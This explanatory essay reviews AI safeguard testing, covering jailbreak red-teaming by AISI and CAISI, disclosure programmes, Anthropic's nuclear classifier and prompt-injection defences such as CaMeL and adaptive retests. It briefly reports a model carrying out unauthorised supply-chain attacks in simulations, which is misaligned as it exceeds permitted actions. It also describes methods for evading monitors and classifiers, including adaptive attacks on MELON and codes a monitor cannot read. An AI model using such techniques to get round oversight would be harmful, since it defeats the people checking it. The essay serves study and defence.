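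OpenAI doesn't say what it changed in that one day. It most likely fixed the software flaws, because hijacking has no quick fix. In OpenAI's tests before release, the model without its surrounding protections resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. But CAISI's attack on OpenAI needed both the software flaws and the hijacking, so fixing the flaws would have been enough to stop it.

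One day is much shorter than the three months of weekly cycles with AISI. An ordinary software flaw is in particular lines of code, and engineers can usually agree on what the code should have done. When a monitor misses a disguised question, there is no faulty line to correct, so its developers have to retrain it and then find out what else it now misses or wrongly blocks.

### Did the safeguards get better?

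According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded all the safeguards, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing.

The number of flags matters a great deal to that argument. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each flag carries a 2% chance of a ban, independently of the others. The chance of surviving $n$ flags is then

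$$0.98^n$$

which is about 82% for ten flags and 13% for a hundred. An attacker with several accounts could spread the flags among them, though OpenAI says it has measures against people who come back under another name.

AISI could not test the bans directly because OpenAI had turned them off for AISI's testers. OpenAI tested them separately by running two days of other red teamers' traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged everyone who had been active, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, but those red teamers had no particular reason to hide what they were doing.

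An attacker might also avoid the flags by developing the jailbreak on another company's model first. In the hijacking contest, CAISI found that attacks developed against the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. This is a little reassuring, because if jailbreaks behave the same way, practising on a weaker model won't help much against a more robust one.

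FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent over two weeks. It found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers of the safeguards but not all, and judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also worried that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated the monitoring might defeat all the safeguards.

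### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, provides a measure that doesn't depend on OpenAI's account. It compares how long an expert red teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes in the earlier system and over seven hours, or about 40 times as long, in the later one.

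AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether one company made both, so the figures can't be credited to the work with OpenAI. Davies, whose team did the timing, called it "a pretty rough metric" and said they were working on better ones. The metric measures how readily the model complies with harmful requests, but AISI warns that a compliant answer may still be wrong or useless to a novice.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the attack on the earlier system was already public. AISI's expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying that known attack, whereas the seven hours were spent inventing a new one for the later system. The comparison leaves out the time someone else had spent inventing the first attack, so the factor of 40 is a bad estimate of how much harder the later system was to break from scratch.

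The seven-hour figure is still a fair description of what an attacker would have faced, because attackers can look things up too, but it applies only to the time of the test. If somebody published the jailbreak, others could repeat it in minutes until the developer blocked it. The time needed to jailbreak a system therefore depends partly on how fast its developer deals with known attacks. OpenAI has a rapid repair team and a bounty programme for biological jailbreaks for this purpose.

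The same measure varies just as much in other comparisons.

| What AISI's experts attacked | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Much of the confusion about jailbreaks arises because a single model can be better protected against some kinds of request than others. After GPT-5 came out, SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, despite about 5,000 hours of red teaming. Such claims can be true without being evidence about the model's biological safeguards. Davies said that a model can look very robust in its system card and then be shown on Twitter producing something toxic, because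 the company defended only some kinds of request heavily.

AISI thinks these differences come mainly from how much effort developers put into safeguards, not from how capable their models are. To check whether more capable models resist attacks better, AISI took attacks from a public contest and compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). Davies noted that models with higher scores did tend to be more resistant, and that the science test is a flawed measure of capability.

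The gap within one model is better evidence that effort is what matters than the weak link with capability, which isn't enough by itself. The model is just as capable when someone asks about pathogens as when they ask about fraud. But some of that gap may have another cause. AISI says that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a developer can block more without annoying ordinary users.

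Greater capability in the main model can even help an attacker. If the model understands a code or language that a weaker monitor doesn't, the attacker can use it to exchange messages with the model that the monitor can't understand.

### AISI's results in 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers. The attack makes expert hours a worse measure, since an attacker with such a tool can use computing power instead of time.

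Two months later, in the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic exchanges. Six hours is close to the longest times needed to jailbreak safeguards against biological misuse a year earlier, and OpenAI had by then added the same kind of two-stage monitoring for cybersecurity. This fits the view that safeguards take longer to break when developers invest more in them, though this is one result on one model.

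OpenAI changed the safeguards several times after AISI's report, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. Finding and fixing weaknesses is much less useful without this last check. OpenAI says that the released system blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside testers, but it doesn't say this about AISI's.

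AISI has also begun to report on the risk from a model's own behaviour, which jailbreak times don't measure. In September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A filter built to stop malicious users may not detect such attacks.

### Researchers without the access

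Most people who find jailbreaks do not meet weekly with the developer. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents its September 2025 work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on what AI companies could learn from software security about handling reports from such people. It covers bounty and disclosure programmes. Professional Security reports that it draws on AISI's experience of judging a red-teaming contest and testing safeguards.

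According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies advised developers to define what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't make a model safe. They left open how to judge the severity of a jailbreak and what to do about one that works on several companies' models.

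*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) suggests that those questions were still open a year later. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave has therefore seen the system from both sides, and he has a stake in how it develops.

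They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report one involving biological or other weapons of mass destruction, a researcher first has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications, and Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

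Secrecy has a purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy agreements that never expire. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

Some other developers may have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several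 disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this claim, at least for attackers who don't adapt.

FAR.AI has contacts inside the companies, but even it can't be sure they will fix the problems it reports. In Gleave's experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable. AISI's testers could read OpenAI's policy and talk to its engineers, so they could settle such disputes during testing, though working so closely may make them less independent. But the public doesn't necessarily learn more from AISI's testers. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that until December 2025 AISI had shared its results mainly with government and AI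 companies.

Anthropic has since begun accepting reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. It did so after the US government reportedly suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model within days of launch over an alleged jailbreak of this kind. Researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing. Anthropic does not pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that its programme for weapons jailbreaks is still tightly restricted, and they attribute the difference to outside pressure, not to the size of the risk.

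They want every developer to publish its grading criteria and accept reports year-round. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them consistently, tell every affected developer at once and publish figures on how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned and coordinating publication. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though developers don't have to take part.

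## A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

Someone who reports a jailbreak normally shows the developer the prompt and the answer and explains the harm. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Anthropic's models. Its testers could not always report problems in the normal way, because the explanation of why an answer is dangerous may itself be a nuclear secret. They then wrote a list of warning signs that they were allowed to share, and Anthropic built a classifier from it.

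### From secret tests to a shareable list

The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to get help with nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders don't know how much risk the testers found.

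In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had gone on to build a safeguard. NNSA staff had used their red teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation that may concern weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a security classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a real-time classifier.

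An indicator lets Anthropic's staff recognise a worrying line of questions without learning the physics that makes it worrying. Similarly, a bank can teach its tellers to notice a customer who makes several cash deposits just under the reporting limit, without telling them anything about the investigations that showed why this matters.

A list of indicators leaves out some of the knowledge behind it, so someone who has only the list can't work out how to handle a case it didn't foresee and has to ask for help. If some of the most telling signs of a weapons project are secret, the NNSA would have had to leave them out, which would make the classifier weakest where the information is most sensitive. Anthropic gives no example of an indicator, so outsiders can't judge how much the list leaves out.

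### Why neither side could do it alone

Anthropic had the models, traffic and engineers, but it didn't know which questions about nuclear technology were concerning. Reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, so a question from a student and one from a weapons programme can look alike to someone who knows neither field well.

Hiring physicists would not have fully solved this, because American law can restrict information about nuclear weapons even when someone works it out from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton University's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that used a helpful-only model to write its training data, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons,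 might create restricted information without knowing it, and would need the government to identify it.

The NNSA had the necessary knowledge but could not read what people ask Claude, because Anthropic has to protect its users' data. Searching private conversations for suspects would also be a very different project for a government agency from helping a company write a filter.

Anthropic says that this, rather than any technical problem, was the hardest part of the work. Its solution was synthetic data, in this case invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless, each with a label. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the labels. Anthropic then used their comments to refine the classifier and repeated the process.

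No user had written these prompts, so the NNSA could read them all. Anthropic's staff were also allowed to see everything in them. Anthropic and the NNSA could therefore discuss the same examples, which they could not have done with real conversations or the results of the secret tests.

### What the test score means

Anthropic reported that, in a preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly. Missed harmful prompts and false alarms are easy to confuse. Axios corrected its story *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), which had first described the 5.2% of harmful conversations that the classifier missed as harmless ones that it had flagged.

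Anthropic doesn't give the number of harmless prompts in the test, but its percentages reveal their share. Since the classifier flagged no harmless prompt, every error was a missed harmful one. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

$$0.052\,h=0.038,\qquad h\approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful and 27% harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that the developers made more than 300 synthetic prompts to validate the system, but it doesn't say whether the published scores come from exactly that set. If they do, the test might, for example, have had 316 prompts, with 85 harmless and 231 harmful, of which the classifier missed 12. Those numbers reproduce all three percentages.

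How much can anyone conclude from 85 harmless prompts and no mistakes? Suppose the classifier's true false positive rate is $p$. The chance that it makes no mistake on $n$ harmless prompts is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

This chance drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So after $n$ trials without an error, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. For 85 prompts that is 3.5%, or about one harmless prompt in 28. The true rate could well be much lower, but 85 prompts are too few to show that.

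The detection rate is better established because it is based on more prompts. With 12 misses out of 231, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%.

Both calculations treat the test prompts as a fair sample of what the classifier will face, which is generous. All of the prompts derive from the NNSA's examples, so they probably resemble each other more than real conversations do. Anthropic also tested and refined the classifier repeatedly, and doesn't say whether it kept a held-out set for the final score, as it did for its jailbreak classifiers. If it didn't, the 94.8% is probably too high.

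### Rare threats and false alarms

A false positive rate of 3.5% may sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on how many of the conversations are harmful, and real traffic is nothing like the test in this respect. Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude's users hold a million conversations on nuclear subjects and that one in 10,000 of them is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations, of which the classifier would detect about 95 at the rate it achieved in the test. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

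| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Harmless test prompts, all labelled correctly, needed to establish the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 95 | 0.3% | 85 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 30,000 |

At 3.5%, the classifier would flag about 370 conversations for each harmful one among them. Someone who spent five minutes on each flag would need nearly 3,000 hours to read them all, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. With the test's mix of prompts, almost 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A smaller share is correct in the first case because there are far more harmless conversations for the classifier to flag by mistake.

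The last column is calculated with the $3/n$ rule. To show that even half of the flags would be correct, Anthropic would need to test the classifier on about 30,000 harmless prompts without it flagging any. Anthropic could easily generate that many prompts, but having NNSA staff check them would take far more effort.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the imaginary million conversations, a useless classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with the 96.2% reported in headlines. In Anthropic's test, a classifier that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate.

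### On real conversations

Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic when it announced the tool, and described this as an experimental addition to its safeguards. Real conversations turned out to be "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones.

The test had produced no false positives, but some appeared later, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. The classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing those events. The $3/n$ rule doesn't account for this kind of error, however large $n$ is. It applies only if future harmless conversations are like the ones in the test, and a crisis changes what thousands of people ask in the same week.

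Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step, hierarchical summarization, which analyses several flagged conversations together. This made them recognisable as discussions of current events. The method suits this sort of mistake because many similar questions about warheads on the day of an air strike have an obvious explanation, even if any one of them may look odd on its own.

A second step can greatly reduce the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. The 35,000 false alarms in the table's first row then shrink to 350, and 90 of the 95 harmful conversations remain. About one in five of the remaining 440 flags is correct, and a team of reviewers could manage that number. The 99% is invented, though. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations the classifier flagged, how many of those the second step cleared,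 or whether it ever cleared one that it shouldn't have. Someone with bad intentions could also disguise harmful questions as discussion of the news.

The classifier had at least one success on live traffic. Some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know that it was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than a staged demonstration, because the red teamers had no reason to write prompts that were easy to flag. But they also weren't trying to evade the classifier. Anthropic has published no adaptive attack on it, and the company's other classifiers did much worse against people who knew about them. Anthropic also hasn't reported that the nuclear classifier has caught an actual attempt to build a weapon, though it might have good reasons not to disclose one.

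### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the whole effort is misconceived. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a bomb as both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

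This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, and the company can't answer it properly while the results of the NNSA's tests stay secret. Still, the argument seems hasty. The government thought Phillips's paper design was worth classifying even though he had compiled it from public sources, and language models are good at combining public sources. A paper design is far from a weapon, and getting the material may be the hardest part. But the classifier is meant to identify people who seem to be working on a weapon, and noticing them could be useful even if Claude's answers were no good.

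Khlaaf has a stronger case about what we can infer about safety from the classifier's test score. The score measures only how often the classifier agrees with the labels. The risk assessment has to address how much danger there was to begin with, and only people with clearance have seen that assessment.

### After the announcement

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other developer appears to have said publicly that it has done so. The NNSA does work with other AI companies. A week after Anthropic's announcement, NNSA (2025) reported that a supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of its laboratories, was running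 OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network for research, not to screen questions.

The partnership's future became uncertain in February 2026, when President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions because it wanted assurances about mass surveillance and about weapons that fire without human involvement. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). It is unclear whether the joint work survived the review.

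Anthropic can keep running its existing classifier without the NNSA's permission. The indicators should also go out of date more slowly than a collection of jailbreaks, since they describe the information a person wants rather than the trick for getting it out of a particular model. But Anthropic can't confidently check new labels or extend the list without help from someone with a security clearance.

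Anthropic's later publications don't settle the matter. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, the month of Trump's order, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The contents list of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear ones. The dispute could explain the difference, but so could a change in thresholds. The February card uses a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, while the thresholds in the July card cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may also have kept testing for nuclear risks without giving them a separate section.

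## Defences against prompt injection

Anthropic's nuclear classifier looks for a dangerous subject, but a prompt injection needn't mention anything dangerous. "Forward this to Sam" is an ordinary request if the user types it and an attack if a stranger has hidden it in a web page. The model receives the user's request and the web page as part of one long text. Because the words are identical in both cases, a safeguard has to establish who is giving the instruction, which language models do badly. Making them more capable doesn't reliably help. Google DeepMind has attacked successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024, and Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to hijack.

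People who know these attacks have used that knowledge to build two kinds of defence. Some turn the attacks into training data, so that the model learns to ignore them. Others assume that some attacks will always succeed, and design the agent so that a successful attack does little harm.

### Training Gemini on successful attacks

Attack-and-retrain is a loop in which researchers generate attacks on the current model, keep the ones that work, pair each with the answer the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. Then they attack the retrained model. The Gemini work shows why it is a mistake to reuse the existing attacks for this last step.

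Shi and colleagues gave the model simulated conversations that contained a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that the attacker had written. An attack succeeded only if the model called the email or calendar tool and passed on the correct detail. The attacker couldn't see the conversation in advance, so one text had to work on hundreds of users.

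Three automated methods wrote the attacks. TAP and Actor Critic produced ordinary language, while Beam Search produced random-looking text. Each method tried a text on the model, checked the result and revised the text. In every setting, at least one of the three found a text that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to make.

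To train Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful attacks across many tools and kinds of private data. It also needed examples of good behaviour, which it produced using a defence from earlier tests on Gemini 2.0. Of the eight add-on defences tested, one of the best was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With this warning, the model often ignored the attack and did the user's task. The team kept those answers and trained Gemini 2.5 to give them without the warning.

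The team first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then used the three methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
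| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate in the table falls from 89% to 42%, but an attacker will use the best method, which still worked on more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. The training data had included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, so TAP's success rate almost halved on email and barely changed on calendar. TAP found its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 with 2,160 queries, half as many as it had needed on Gemini 2.0.

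Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new attacks they would have overestimated how well their model resisted prompt injection. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, which they think may have made it easier to manipulate.

Shi and colleagues got a much better result when they put the warning back. TAP's calendar attack succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with the warning, compared with 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning. Most of the protection evidently came from the warning, but its drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for instance to give a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and might do worse against a longer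 attack.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which surrounds the model with ordinary software to limit what a hijacked model can do.

Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Find the new rent in my landlord's latest email and send it to my sister." One model, the planner, sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the rent, looks up the sister's address in Ana's contacts and sends the figure there. A second model then reads the email to find the rent. This model has no tools and can only fill in a blank in the program.

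Suppose someone hides an instruction in the email telling the agent to send Ana's bank statements to a stranger. The instruction may completely fool the second model, but the program has no step that fetches bank statements, and nothing in the email can add one.

A fixed plan isn't always enough. If Ana had asked the agent to send the figure to "the address in the email", the attacker could have supplied the recipient without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this against written rules before it acts. A rule might allow the agent to send Ana's data to people in her contacts but require it to ask her before sending the data to anyone else.

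This defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker. In terms of the house example, it is a redesign. But it protects Ana only against actions she didn't ask for. The landlord's email can still make the second model report the wrong rent, and the agent will then send the wrong figure to her sister. If Ana only wants a summary of the email, an attacker can distort the summary. If the rules make the agent ask her permission too often, she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

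CaMeL also makes the agent harder to build, because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, contrasts this with an ordinary agent, which can look at the output and adapt. The paper's agents became reasonably useful only when each tool's description specified the exact format of its output, an addition the original CaMeL tests had also needed. The paper regards adding these formats as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

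Writing better tool descriptions won't help if the user's request is vague. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides requests to agents into three kinds. In the first, the user gives the action and all the details. In the second, the user names the action but the agent has to find details, such as an amount, in the material it reads. In the third, the user leaves the action itself open, as in "do whatever this email asks". Attacks on the agents tested succeeded far more often with open requests. A planner given only an open request has no action to plan, so it must either ask the user what to do or follow the email, and following the email gives up the protection. Ma and colleagues think people typically give agents requests of the vaguer kinds, since the point of an agent is to avoid spelling everything out.

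### The people who broke earlier defences

Two of CaMeL's ten authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, were well known for breaking other people's defences. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images known as adversarial examples. In 2020 Tramèr led a study that broke thirteen more defences, all of which had already passed tests with adaptive attacks. He and Edoardo Debenedetti, CaMeL's first author, had also helped create AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking and other tools that many researchers use to test agents against prompt injection.

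The most useful lesson they took from that experience was probably not to rely on detecting attacks. Shi and colleagues, four of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe it as treating the model as an untrusted component.

Designing an alternative to detectors takes more than knowing how they fail. CaMeL's main ideas, keeping instructions separate from data and controlling where data can flow, are decades old and come from ordinary software security. The team needed people who knew that literature as well as people who knew the attacks. This fits the disagreement between Schneier and Ranum fairly well, since experience of breaking systems led the team to the kind of compartments that Ranum had recommended.

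### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Five members of the CaMeL team, including Carlini and Tramèr, worked on it with researchers from several companies and universities. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks in the retest got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

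The researchers used four kinds of attack and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence. The first adjusts the text using gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the model's output. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they succeed. The third keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model produce variations on the best ones. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants. None of these ideas was new, but the researchers tuned each attack to the defence it faced and used far more computing power than the original tests had.

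| Defence | How it works | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text, tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 100% |
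| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 95% |

Attacks on MELON show how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a dummy task, summarising what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON flags an injection. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, with attacks that happened to work only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a full description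 of MELON, it soon found a way to make the injection do nothing during the dummy task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The original tests were misleading mainly because they used old attacks. MetaSecAlign, for example, reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo's fixed set of injections, but in the retest 96% succeeded in the same simulated workplace. Fixed sets are small, and some designers had built their defences using similar examples, so a good score could mean only that the defence recognised examples of that kind. Other designers had run automated attacks, but these were generic, had small budgets and weren't adapted to the defence. Automatic graders also introduced errors, because an attack can fool the grader as well as the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

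The retest was deliberately harsh. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, and so could learn whether a change had helped even when the filter still blocked the text. Few real attackers would have that information. Ma and colleagues later tested a weaker attacker that saw only whether each attempt worked and didn't know which defence it faced. On one small model, PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but this attacker still got through 28% of the time. That is well below the retest's 71%, though the two tests used different set-ups and aren't strictly comparable.

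Five of the fourteen people who ran the retest had designed CaMeL, a rival to the defences they were breaking, and CaMeL wasn't among the twelve. Unlike CaMeL, none of the twelve works by limiting what the agent may do, so we can't learn from the study whether that approach is better. Ma and colleagues, who had no part in CaMeL, provide some evidence that it is. On the same small model, five of the ten defences they tested scored nearly perfectly against fixed attacks. Their adaptive attacker got through four of the five but failed against Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. They conclude that defences of this type offer real protection, but that most of the ten either were insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

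### Builders as testers

The retest looks like a strong argument for keeping testers separate from builders. The people who designed these defences also tested them, and reported near-zero success rates for attacks that outsiders later got to work almost every time. Schneier's point that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves applies here too.

But the Gemini team also tested its own work, and it published the 94.6% figure. The team knew how to attack, and it apparently had little to gain from a good score, because Google would have to deal with real attacks either way. An academic who proposes a defence needs a good score to get the paper accepted, and so has an incentive to stop testing after getting one. Skill and incentives seem to explain the difference better than independence does.

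Nasr and colleagues still advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, because the designer is often in the best position to know where a defence is weak. They also ask designers to publish their code and make the defence easy for other people to attack. Designers' own testing isn't sufficient, as the thirteen defences of 2020 showed, but a serious attempt will at least catch the easy failures before somebody else does.

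### OpenAI's automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues were pessimistic about training on a fixed set of attacks, but less so about training in which the attacks change as the model does. In image recognition, only the second kind of training had produced meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack used in training. OpenAI has since tried it on language models at great expense.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack Atlas, its browser, whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again as needed. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning,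 so OpenAI's attacker should learn faster than theirs.

In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks that had succeeded against it and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. CAISI had hijacked ChatGPT Agent five months earlier, which showed that such attacks were a practical problem. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

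Seven months later, the company did publish figures for a larger version of the same idea. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as getting the agent to leak data, and control over one thing the agent will read, such as a single search result. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the attack works, but nothing if it changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they can't earn it by refusing to do anything.

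When the attacker trained against only one defender, it tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. When it trained against several with different weaknesses, it learned to study each one first, and an attack it found for one often failed on the others.

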